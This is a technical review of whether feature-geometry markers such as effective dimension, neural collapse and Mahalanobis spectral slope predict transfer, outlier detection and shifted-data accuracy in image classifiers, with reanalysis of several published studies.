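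Test accuracy has the same problem as entropy. Its correlation with transfer is positive in all five AdamW settings but negative in nine of the 11 SGD settings. For VGG-19 with SGD it is −0.96, the strongest correlation in the chart. Among those networks, the ones that did worst on CIFAR-10 gave the best features for CIFAR-100. Low test accuracy would be an excellent marker there if we knew the sign of the correlation in advance, but we can't determine it from the ID data.

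The simpler feature statistics predict transfer better than Chou and colleagues' summary suggests. Sparsity never has a clearly negative correlation with transfer, and its median correlation is higher than that of numerical rank, although Chou and colleagues describe measures such as sparsity as weakly and inconsistently related to transfer. If the code follows their formula, networks with more active features transferred better. The average distance between images of the same class correlates positively with transfer in every setting.

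The 16 settings are not 16 separate experiments, because the two ImageNet settings test ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks on a second set of new classes. Their correlations are close to those for CIFAR-100. The number of networks also varies. The poster plots five designs whose correlations match the AdamW settings, and the p-values imply about 48 networks for four of them but only about 32 for EfficientNet.

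Chou and colleagues also computed the markers on ID training images and found similarly strong relations, so the result doesn't depend on held-out images. A 2025 workshop paper, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, had already used training images to show the main result, that networks whose classes occupied fewer dimensions transferred worse, across designs, sizes, optimizers and datasets. It is a precursor of the conference paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

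### Why some markers did better than others

Chou and colleagues suspect that NC1 and numerical rank are less reliable because their designers relied on mathematical intuition instead of starting from the classification task. The logit markers relate to the task, but Chou and colleagues think they discard too much of the information in the features.

The participation ratio complicates the first part of this explanation. It does not measure how hard the classes are to separate, yet its correlation is within 0.06 of effective dimension's in 12 of the 16 settings. The advantage of a task-based measure comes mainly from the other four, especially VGG-19 and EfficientNet with AdamW, where the participation ratio's correlation falls to 0.24 and 0.20 while effective dimension's stays at 0.79 and 0.70. In most settings, measuring dimension at all seems to matter more than measuring it with reference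 to the task.

Lost information can't fully explain the results for entropy either. If entropy had discarded everything relevant to transfer, its correlations with transfer would be close to zero, but they are at least 0.5 in absolute value in ten of the 16 settings. The correlations also change sign between settings, which suggests that several things affect entropy. For example, stronger weight decay could raise entropy by shrinking the logits, while a training setting that blurs the boundaries between classes could raise it by making the features worse. Whether higher entropy goes with better transfer would then depend on which effect varied most among the networks. The published correlations aren't enough to test this explanation, but rescaling each network's logits before computing entropy would test it.

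### Corrupted images reverse the result

Chou and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10C, which contains corrupted images of classes the networks saw in training. They report results for the five designs trained with SGD on six of the 19 corruption types (Gaussian noise, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression).

ID test accuracy was the best predictor on these images, although it did not always work. The geometric markers followed different patterns for different corruptions, and the link between low dimension and poor performance did not hold. Chou and colleagues conclude that this link is specific to new classes.

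In the transfer results for the same five designs trained with SGD, test accuracy correlates with performance on CIFAR-100 at −0.96 for VGG-19, −0.89 for MobileNet, −0.53 for EfficientNet, −0.24 for DenseNet and 0.17 for ResNet-18. For most of these designs, choosing the network with the best test accuracy would help with blurred or noisy pictures of familiar classes but hurt with new classes. Users therefore need to know which kind of change to expect before choosing a marker.

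### Training settings as a hidden cause

A marker can correlate with transfer because a training setting affects both. Suppose networks trained with low weight decay have an effective dimension of about 5 and a probe accuracy of about 60%, while those trained with high weight decay have a dimension of about 3 and an accuracy of about 50%. Even if dimension and accuracy are unrelated among networks with the same weight decay, the correlation over all the networks will be strong. In that case, the marker doesn't help predict accuracy once the weight decay is known.

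In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in a related setting. They tried to predict the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on its training images and its error on new images from the same source. They tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks, varying seven training and design settings with three values each. They stopped training every network at the same cross-entropy loss, because differences in the final loss could themselves predict the gap. Chou and colleagues instead trained every network for a fixed number of passes.

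Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by each measure and by their generalization gap, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. They also averaged τ over small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. To show why the averaging matters, they imagined a measure that captures a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth. It would reach a respectable τ of 0.362 over all the networks, but the average over one setting at a time would be only 0.11, because the measure tracks only depth.

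The settings themselves also served as a baseline. When only weight decay varied, ranking networks by weight decay gave a τ of 0.735, while one of the best measures, based on how far the weights can change before training errors increase, gave 0.741. When only the learning rate varied, ranking by learning rate gave 0.733 and the measure gave 0.762. The measure had the advantage that one formula worked for several settings, but when only one setting varied, it added little to knowing that setting's value.

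Chou and colleagues did not compare their markers with the learning rate and weight decay, so their correlations could partly reflect the same effect. Because they used three random seeds, one could check this by taking each network's marker and probe accuracy, subtracting the averages for the three networks with identical settings, and correlating what remains. A strong correlation would show that the marker also reflects differences that the settings don't cause, but a weak one would be harder to interpret, because networks that differ only in their seed may transfer almost equally well.

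Jiang and colleagues propose a more general test of how much information a measure gives about the gap once some of the settings are known. They compute this for every choice of up to two settings and keep the lowest result, so a measure that only stands in for one or two settings scores near zero. The output entropy of their networks scored only 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the gap also changed sign, from a τ of 0.632 when depth varied to −0.529 when the dropout rate varied. Chou and colleagues found similar sign changes, although the two studies tried to predict different things.

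### Averages can hide failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging over settings and instead judges each measure by its worst result across a family of situations. A measure that works for most changes but fails completely for one can still have a good average, yet it will mislead a user who makes that one change.

One study tested how well 24 measures predicted which of two training runs had the larger generalization gap, using more than 1.6 million pairs of runs. By the worst-case standard, none did better than chance. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one kind of change between runs, including some measures that did well on average. The measures did best with changes in the amount of training data and worst with changes in width and depth. *Position* (2025) has since argued that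 many such measures are fragile.

Effective dimension does well by this standard if the situations are the 16 settings on the poster, because its lowest correlation is 0.62. The participation ratio does much worse, with a lowest correlation of 0.20 despite a median of 0.80. But each setting pools 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, while Dziugaite and colleagues looked at changes to one hyperparameter at a time. Effective dimension could still fail for some of those narrower changes.

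Chou and colleagues calculate correlations within one design, and their ImageNet results show how pooling designs could mislead. The older weights for RegNetY-400MF, a small convolutional network, have an effective dimension of 10.98 and a probe accuracy of 84.9% on flowers. The large vision transformer ViT-L/16 has a lower dimension, 9.56, but a higher accuracy, 99.6%. Higher dimension may indicate better transfer within one design, but it isn't reliable for choosing between designs.

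Dziugaite and colleagues also warn against demanding too much of a marker. They discuss a classifier whose error seems to depend on the size of its weights, even though rescaling the weights after training doesn't change its predictions. The size can still be informative about classifiers trained in the usual way. A marker doesn't have to cause good transfer to be useful, but it does have to keep working when the training settings change, which can be tested by holding out some settings.

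### Li and colleagues' test on language tasks

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran such a test on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They trained 270 of them to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. Every training string either was correctly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get them all right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The OOD strings, such as "())(", have equal numbers but are not nested, so a network's answers on them show which rule it follows. These strings are a new kind of input, but the task and its two possible answers stay the same.

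All the networks had an ID accuracy of at least 99% but behaved very differently on the OOD strings. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this difference in the attention heads, which assign weights to the positions in a string. Using only ID strings, they found that some networks had a head that consistently distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on OOD strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

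They then compared three ways to predict whether an unseen network would follow the nesting rule. One used the attention pattern, another general statistics of the attention weights, and the third only the number of layers, heads per layer and weight decay. The table gives AUROCs, first for a random split of the networks and then for networks whose combination of depth and weight decay did not appear in the fitting data.

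| Predictor | Random split | Unseen combination |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Design and training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On the random split, the settings alone beat both attention-based predictors. On a new combination of settings, the settings alone were close to chance, while the attention measures kept much of their predictive power. An internal measure can therefore score high on a random split without being needed, or score below the settings there and still be useful. The equivalent test for Chou and colleagues' markers would fit the relation on some learning rates and weight decays and check it on the others.

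Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. An attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. Differences in design or training settings could not explain this result, because these were the same for all the models.

The pattern could predict the behaviour without causing it. When the researchers forced every head in the bracket networks to weight all earlier positions equally, some networks followed the nesting rule less often, as one would expect, but others followed it more often, even though they also had a head that predicted the rule. In the question task, removing the pattern made almost no difference.

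These results support the general idea of predicting OOD behaviour from ID measurements, but the researchers knew the two candidate rules and could look for a pattern related to one of them. Users of Chou and colleagues' markers can't do this, because the markers are meant for tasks that nobody has specified yet. The approach may also not extend to large models. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a language model's activations and asked them to predict how its behaviour would change after an edit to the prompt. These agents did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

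### Twenty public designs

Public ImageNet models allow a test under training settings that the markers' designers did not control. Chou and colleagues took 20 designs from PyTorch's collection, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights have higher ImageNet accuracy because of changes such as stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. Chou and colleagues had already chosen effective dimension and utility in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so this was a fair test of that choice.

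For each design, Chou and colleagues predicted that the weights with clearly higher values of both markers would transfer better. These were the older weights in 14 designs and the newer weights in one, while the markers gave no clear prediction in the other five. They then trained linear probes on nine datasets covering pets, flowers, food, plants and animals, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions. They report that 73.02% of the predictions were correct, compared with 37.22% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy.

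Some of the differences are large. For RegNetX-1.6GF, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7%, but probe accuracy falls from 54.0% to 40.5% on cars and from 40.4% to 23.0% on aircraft. Choosing between the weights by ImageNet accuracy would have lowered probe accuracy by more than 13 percentage points on each task.

Other geometric markers also did well. Chou and colleagues tried NC1, numerical rank, within-class distance and the participation ratio, alone and in pairs with one another or with the original two. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, and some alternatives slightly beat the original pair. They don't list the logit markers for this test, so we can't tell from it how confidence, entropy or energy would have compared.

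### Recounting the predictions

The two headline percentages come from different sets of comparisons. The 73.02% figure is 92 correct predictions out of 126, covering 14 designs on nine datasets. The text mentions 15 designs with a verdict, but the paper's table lists only 14. The poster adds the missing one, a ResNeXt with five of nine predictions correct. Including it gives 97 of 135, or 71.9%. The 37.22% figure matches 67 of 180, so it seems to cover all 20 designs, including those without a verdict.

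The next table compares the rules on the same basis and adds a simple alternative, always choosing the older weights. All the counts except the 92 are calculated from the published accuracies and percentages. One comparison is a tie and counts as wrong for every rule.

| Rule | 14 designs (126 comparisons) | 15 designs (135 comparisons) | 20 designs (180 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dimension and utility | 92 (73.0%) | 97 (71.9%) | No verdict for 5 designs |
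| Always the older weights | 85 (67.5%) | 90 (66.7%) | About 112 (62%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 (31.7%) | 44 (32.6%) | 67 (37.2%) |

On equal terms, ImageNet accuracy does even worse than Chou and colleagues report. But the markers make only seven more correct predictions than a rule of always choosing the older weights, and all seven come from Wide ResNet-50. For that design, the markers favoured the newer weights, which did better on eight of nine datasets, while the older weights did better on the other. In every other design with a prediction, the markers favoured the older weights too. The markers with accuracies near 62% may therefore be no better than a preference for older weights, although each marker may have produced predictions for a different set of designs.

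The designs where the markers favoured neither set of weights offer some support for the markers. Subtracting the 15-design count from the 20-design count shows that the newer weights won 23 of 45 comparisons on these designs, almost an even split. Where the markers favoured the older weights, those weights won 89 of 126 comparisons, or 71%. The markers therefore favoured neither set where neither was generally better, which a rule based only on age could not do. However, this pattern comes from only a handful of designs.

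The nine results for each design also depend on the same two networks, so the 126 comparisons provide much less evidence than 126 independent trials would. Eight of the 14 designs belong to the RegNet family, where the markers were right in 58 of 72 comparisons. On the three vision transformers, they were right in only 12 of 27. The transformers also involve a different kind of comparison, since the file names suggest that their "older" weights come from training only a final linear classifier on ImageNet, and their "newer" ones from training the whole network on it.

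The success rate varies by dataset too. The markers were right in all 14 designs for food and 13 for flowers, but in only seven for places and four for pets. On pets, the newer weights did better in 11 designs. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so many of the pet classes are hardly new to these networks. This fits the results on corrupted images, where ID accuracy was also a better predictor when the classes were familiar.

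The advantage of the older weights may also disappear if the user trains the whole network on the new task. When Chou and colleagues did this for flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracies, though training sometimes progressed faster at first with the older weights. The markers therefore matter most to users who keep the features frozen or can do only a little training.

### Separating the markers from the training recipe

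The results for public models have two possible explanations. The markers may identify features that transfer well, whatever the training method. Or the newer recipe may both lower the markers and harm transfer, in which case the markers would mainly indicate which recipe was used. Label smoothing, for example, could have both effects by pulling the members of each class closer together. If the second explanation is right, the markers are still useful when training details are undisclosed, as they often are, but there is less reason to trust them for models trained with the next recipe.

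A direct test would compare several networks trained with the same recipe. If effective dimension still predicted which of them transferred best, the difference between the old and new recipes couldn't be the reason. Another test would start from the old recipe and add one change at a time. If the markers track feature quality, they should fall when a change harms transfer and stay level or rise when it doesn't. It would also help to test more designs like Wide ResNet-50, where the newer weights score better on the markers, since only in these cases does the markers' prediction differ from simply choosing the older weights.

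Researchers could also add a training penalty that directly raises or lowers the dimension, similar to the geometry-aware training that Chou and colleagues suggest for future work. If transfer clearly improved, that would be evidence that dimension itself matters. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, such a penalty can make training harder or duplicate something the optimizer already does.

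## Do the markers predict how well a model detects outliers?

Some markers predict detection, but only for particular detectors or among similar networks. One summary of feature geometry tracks detection by Mahalanobis distance across many public models. In-distribution accuracy predicts detection well within a family of networks, but less well when training methods differ. Across layers of the same network, greater neural collapse is associated with better detection and worse transfer, but it doesn't reliably rank separately trained networks.

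### Why transfer and detection can come apart

A linear probe needs features that separate the new classes from one another, while a detector needs features that separate the new classes from the old ones. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network places apples and bottles in one tight cluster, far from its ten known classes. A detector could flag them all as outliers, but a probe couldn't separate the apples from the bottles. If another network places apples among the trucks and bottles among the ships, a probe could separate them easily, but no score computed from those features could distinguish an apple from a truck.

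Detection also depends on the score. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz compared ten scores on 21 public networks in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2026). For one version of the vision transformer EVA-02, the FPR95 was 34.3% with the maximum logit and 56.5% with the class-conditional Mahalanobis score. For a large DeiT III transformer, the figures were 65.9% and 36.6%. No single number can rank these two networks correctly for both scores. (ID images are the positive class for every FPR95 in this section.)

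### ID accuracy as a predictor

The simplest candidate marker is ordinary test accuracy. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained small networks on some classes of a dataset and used the remaining classes as outliers. They repeated this on several standard datasets, with three training methods and five divisions of the classes. Test accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting the outliers.

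That figure pools datasets of very different difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to reject, while Tiny ImageNet is hard on both counts. Much of the correlation could therefore come from differences between the datasets, and that part would not help a user choose between two networks for the same task.

Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet test avoids this problem, because every network has the same 1,000 known classes. The researchers took two sets of 1,000 new classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, one close in meaning to the known classes and one distant. Across network designs, accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.88 for the close set and 0.63 for the distant one. Within the ResNet family, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pretraining data had included some of the classes treated as new.

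Vaze and colleagues also raised accuracy deliberately, through longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing. On Tiny ImageNet, the softmax score's AUROC rose from a previously published 0.577 to 0.827. This is better evidence than a correlation, although any of the changes could have improved detection directly rather than by raising accuracy.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 public ImageNet classifiers. An earlier outlier collection, ImageNet-O, consisted of images chosen to fool a ResNet-50, and every other network in the study did better on it than the ResNet-50 did. To avoid such a bias, they built a separate test for each network:

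1. Take the ImageNet-21K classes outside the usual 1,000, and remove those that overlap with a known class. For example, "bear" has to go because "brown bear" is a known class.
2. Average the network's softmax confidence over 150 images of each remaining class. A higher average means that the class is harder to reject.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
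4. Pick 11 groups, evenly spaced from the easiest to the hardest, and test the network on 50 other images of each class.

Detection fell to near chance at the hardest level. People would make some of the same mistakes. For example, every network labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that viceroys closely resemble.

Galil and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to detect outliers better, as did networks whose confidence ranked correct predictions above mistakes. The second result matters for logit markers because it means a within-ID AUROC can carry some information about outlier detection. However, this result is for detection by softmax confidence and may not extend to other scores.

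Janiak and colleagues disagree, writing that accuracy is not a reliable proxy for detection. Their 21 networks are all transformers, with accuracies from 75.8% to 86.1%. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and FPR95, calculated from their published results. A negative value means more accurate networks tended to detect outliers better.

| Score | Rank correlation of accuracy with FPR95 |
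|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.65 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | −0.55 |
| Maximum softmax | −0.18 |
| Maximum logit | 0.23 |

With 21 networks, the last two values are too small to distinguish from zero. Accuracy therefore predicts detection moderately well for Mahalanobis scores and hardly at all for the two logit scores. Janiak and colleagues support their claim with accuracy gaps of more than 10 percentage points that bring no better detection. Only one pair of networks in their full table has such a gap, and the more accurate network in that pair detected outliers better with all ten scores.

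Two transformers of the same size, both trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, are a better example. The DeiT III version is 83.5% accurate and the plain version 77.1%. DeiT III's FPR95 is slightly lower with the Mahalanobis score (43.3% against 45.7%) but clearly higher with the maximum logit (59.2% against 50.4%). The training recipe changed the logits in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

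Differences between the networks compared can explain why the studies' results differ. ResNets differ mainly in size, so accuracy and detection can improve together. Janiak and colleagues' networks differ in pretraining data and training method, and they cover a narrow range of accuracy, which weakens any correlation. Their comparison is closer to the one a user makes when choosing between two strong networks trained in different ways.

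### A geometric summary for Mahalanobis detectors

Janiak and colleagues studied why the same detector works on some networks and fails on others. With ImageNet as ID data, they tested the class-conditional, relative and global Mahalanobis scores on 22 transformers from seven families: BEiT v2, CLIP, DeiT III, DINOv2, EVA-02, MAE and the original ViT. The outliers came from NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and a collection of textures.

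The class-conditional score's FPR95, averaged over the five collections, ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%. The relative score did better on 15 of the 22 networks and helped most on those that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For example, it lowered the FPR95 from 53.2% to 39.8% on a ViT trained only on ImageNet-21K, but it raised it from 33.8% to 41.4% on DINOv2. Networks trained on ImageNet-21K may have an advantage on SSB-hard because its classes come from ImageNet-21K.

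The researchers then looked for properties of the ID features that would predict these differences. They settled on two numbers. The first is the local intrinsic dimension, $m$, which estimates how many directions the features vary in around a typical image. If $r_j$ is the distance from a feature vector to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

$$\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}$$

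They use $k = 50$ and average over the dataset. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet, the number of neighbours grows with the square of the distance, so the estimate is about 2.

The second number is the slope of the within-class spectrum, $s$. The researchers take the covariance matrix that the class-conditional score uses, sort its variances from largest to smallest, and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

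$$\ln\lambda_i \approx a + s\,i$$

If each variance is 1% smaller than the one before, $s$ is about −0.01. A steep slope means a few directions account for most of the variation within classes. The summary is the product $m\lvert s\rvert$, and networks with a lower product had a lower FPR95. The slides for *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* give a correlation of about −0.85, which is probably negative because the plotted product keeps the slope's minus sign.

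This is a strong relation, but two things may inflate it. The researchers compared 17 kinds of measure, ten of them on three different matrices, so some of the product's success may be luck. A test on new networks would show how much. The slope also depends on the number of features. If the log variance falls by 7 in total, $\lvert s\rvert$ is about 0.018 for a small transformer with 384 features and 0.007 for a large one with 1,024. Larger networks therefore tend to get a lower product, and they often also detect better. In one ViT series, the FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 35.7% to 25.3% as size increased. But most of the 22 networks have the same intermediate size, so the number of features can't explain the whole correlation.

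Janiak and colleagues interpret the product as a trade-off in which features with few local directions need compact classes and features with more can work with looser ones. This interpretation doesn't fit the result well, because they treat a steep slope as a sign of compact classes, but at a given local dimension a steeper slope raises the product and goes with worse detection.

Their other explanation, based on the stability of the score, is more convincing. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of an input's offset $\delta$ from the class centre, multiplied by a factor that depends on direction:

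$$D = \lVert\delta\rVert^2\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the squared length along the $i$-th principal direction. With variances of 1 and 0.01, an offset of length 1 gives a $D$ of 1 along the first direction and 100 along the second, compared with 1 and 2 for variances of 1 and 0.5. A steep spectrum can therefore make the distances of ID images vary widely. The detector then needs a looser threshold to accept 95% of them, so it also accepts more outliers.

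If features were exactly normally distributed, the slope would not have this effect, because offsets along low-variance directions would be correspondingly short. The explanation therefore holds only if real features deviate from a normal distribution.

### Rescaling the features

The length of a feature vector can vary a lot between images, and this variation affects the covariance matrix. Janiak and colleagues control it with radially scaled normalization:

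$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

The direction stays the same, and the length becomes $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. The table shows the effect on two vectors, of length 4 and 9.

| $\beta$ | (4, 0) becomes | (0, 9) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (16, 0) | (0, 81) |
| 0 | (4, 0) | (0, 9) |
| 0.5 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.11) |

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives every vector a length of 1, so only direction remains. Values above 1 reverse the order of the vectors' lengths, so the longest becomes the shortest. Length can help detection, as it does in Liu and Qin's score, so removing it entirely isn't always wise.

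To choose $\beta$ without outliers, Janiak and colleagues rescale the ID features with values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2 and compute $m\lvert s\rvert$ for each. They average the products at the two ends of the range, then pick the $\beta$ in between whose product differs most from that average. For products of 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09, the two ends average 0.085, so the rule picks the third value of $\beta$.

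The table gives the FPR95 averaged over five outlier collections and 12 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Score | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta$ chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

Most of the gain comes from setting $\beta$ to 1. For the class-conditional score, choosing $\beta$ separately for each network adds 0.7 points (1.2 on near outliers and 0.4 on far ones). Across all 21 networks, the chosen value did better than $\beta = 1$ on 13, the same on two and worse on six. On a large EVA-02 model, the FPR95 was 40.2% with the chosen value and 37.0% without rescaling. These differences are small compared with the gap of more than 30 points between the best and worst networks.

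The rule also reveals a problem with using the product as a marker. Networks with a lower product tend to detect outliers better, but within a single network the product usually rises and then falls as $\beta$ increases, so the rule usually picks the $\beta$ with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relation across networks need not hold within one. But if the product directly measured how well features support detection, the relation would have the same sign in both cases.

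Their stability account is of limited help here. They fitted a formula based on local dimension, slope and the spectrum's curvature to the variability of the ID distances as $\beta$ changed. Even with three coefficients fitted separately for each network, the median rank correlation was 0.54.

### Does neural collapse help detection?

Collapse should make outliers easier to detect because tight clusters leave more empty space where outliers can fall. This fails if the network maps a new class onto an existing cluster, as a network trained on cats may do with dogs.

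Harun and colleagues tested the idea by building networks with an encoder that resists collapse and a projector that encourages it. The encoder supplies features for transfer. The projector has two layers, with weights frozen in the symmetrical arrangement that full collapse produces, and it sits between the encoder and the classifier.

To keep the encoder's features spread out, they add a penalty to the classification loss:

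$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\Big(\min_{i\neq n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert\Big)$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the $n$-th feature vector in a batch of $N$, rescaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The penalty grows as nearest neighbours move closer together. Halving the distance between every feature and its nearest neighbour adds 0.035 to the loss, and the loss would become infinite if the features merged.

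They trained three designs on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. They measured transfer by probe error and detection with the energy score. One of the eight datasets, ImageNet-R, contains artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, so some of its classes may be among the 100 used for training. The table gives averages over all eight datasets. A lower NC1 means more collapse, and lower percentages are better.

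| Network and layer | NC1 | Probe error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| VGG17, ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |
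| ViT-Tiny, ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |

Within each modified network, the projector is more collapsed than the encoder, and it detects outliers better but transfers worse. Harun and colleagues' correlations across the layers of one VGG17 follow the same pattern. But layers differ in depth as well as collapse, and deeper layers are more specialised for the training task, so collapse may not be the only cause.

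The ordinary networks don't fit the pattern. The ordinary VGG17 and ResNet-18 are more collapsed than the modified encoders but worse at detecting outliers, and the same is true of the ordinary ViT-Tiny compared with the modified projector.

The ordinary networks are also an unusually weak baseline. On two of them, energy did no better than random scoring, which gives an FPR95 of 95%. Liang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 50.5% for energy on an ImageNet ResNet-50, though with different outliers. Some of the improvement Harun and colleagues report may therefore come from fixing a problem specific to their training setup.

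Their variations on the VGG17 allow a closer look, since each row below is a separately trained network of nearly the same design.

| VGG17 variant | NC1 of projector | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Main version | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.8% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
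| Projector output not rescaled to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.9% |

Harun and colleagues point out that freezing the projector and rescaling its output both increase collapse and improve detection. But the two most collapsed variants detect worse than the main version, one of them by 22 points. Across all six networks, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is about −0.2, whereas the theory predicts a clearly positive one. Six networks are too few to rule out a relation, but these results give no reason to use NC1 to choose between trained models.

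### One marker, two signs

Where the trade-off does hold, the same marker value indicates better performance on one aim and worse performance on the other. In the modified VGG17, choosing the layer with the lower NC1 reduces the FPR95 by 22.5 points but raises the probe error by 24.5 points.

Higher accuracy may also go with better detection but worse transfer across networks. It went with better detection in Vaze and colleagues' ResNets, but had a correlation of −0.96 with transfer among the VGG-19 networks that Chou and colleagues trained with SGD. Similarly, stronger augmentation and label smoothing were among the changes that improved detection for Vaze and colleagues, but they are also part of the newer ImageNet recipe whose weights usually transferred worse. These results come from different networks and datasets, so a proper test would measure detection and transfer on the same models.

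It is harder to predict whether detection improves or worsens as feature dimension rises. If collapse helps detection, the low-dimensional features that Chou and colleagues treat as a warning sign for transfer should be good for detection. Janiak and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for Mahalanobis scores. At a given local dimension, their results favour a flatter within-class spectrum, which usually means a higher participation ratio. A higher participation ratio also went with better transfer, so a network could do well at both detection and transfer. None of these studies tested whether effective dimension predicts detection, so there is no direct evidence for using it as a detection marker in either direction.

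One network can provide both abilities from different layers. Harun and colleagues' version of VGG17 uses its encoder for transfer and its projector for detecting outliers. Compared with the ordinary VGG17, it lowered the probe error from 49.5% to 41.9% and the FPR95 from 94.9% to 65.1%, while its error on the original classes rose only from 12.2% to 12.6%. A marker computed from the encoder's features in such a network describes the part used for transfer, so it can't replace a measurement of the projector.

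## Do the markers predict accuracy when the classes stay the same?

When a classifier is used at a new hospital or with a new camera but its classes stay the same, ordinary ID accuracy is the baseline for judging other markers. It ranks models well under many mild shifts, but it can't separate models that reach the same ID accuracy by relying on different cues, and it can rank models in reverse order when a cue's relationship to the classes reverses. Unlabelled images from the new setting can be used to estimate accuracy there, but the estimate depends on an assumption that can't be tested with those images.

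### ID accuracy and the linear trend

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that ID and OOD accuracy rise together along a line. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe this trend as almost systematic in that study. The line appears after a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\mathrm{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

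Here $a_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ are the two accuracies, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With the made-up values $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = -0.7$, ID accuracies of 90% and 95% correspond to OOD accuracies of 72% and 83%. Ranking models requires only that $\beta$ is positive. To predict the OOD accuracy itself, someone has to fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using other models and labelled OOD images.

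Mania and Sra, cited by Teney and colleagues, attribute the linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy to mild shifts. It appears when similar images are about as common in both settings, and when a weaker model rarely gets an image right that a stronger one gets wrong. Chou and colleagues' results on corrupted images roughly fit this explanation, since ID accuracy was the best predictor there, though not a dependable one.

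### Equal accuracy from different cues

A network may reach the same ID accuracy with any of several cues, and training on ID data doesn't determine which one it uses. D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call this underspecification. Li and colleagues' bracket networks are an example, because counting brackets and checking their nesting worked equally well on ID strings.

In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers from six starting points on several datasets, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. According to the supplement, networks that started from random weights averaged 93.4% accuracy on ID images and 68.6% on images from new hospitals. Those pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images averaged 91.2% and 83.6%. Choosing the starting point with the higher ID accuracy would have lowered accuracy at the new hospitals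 by 15 percentage points.

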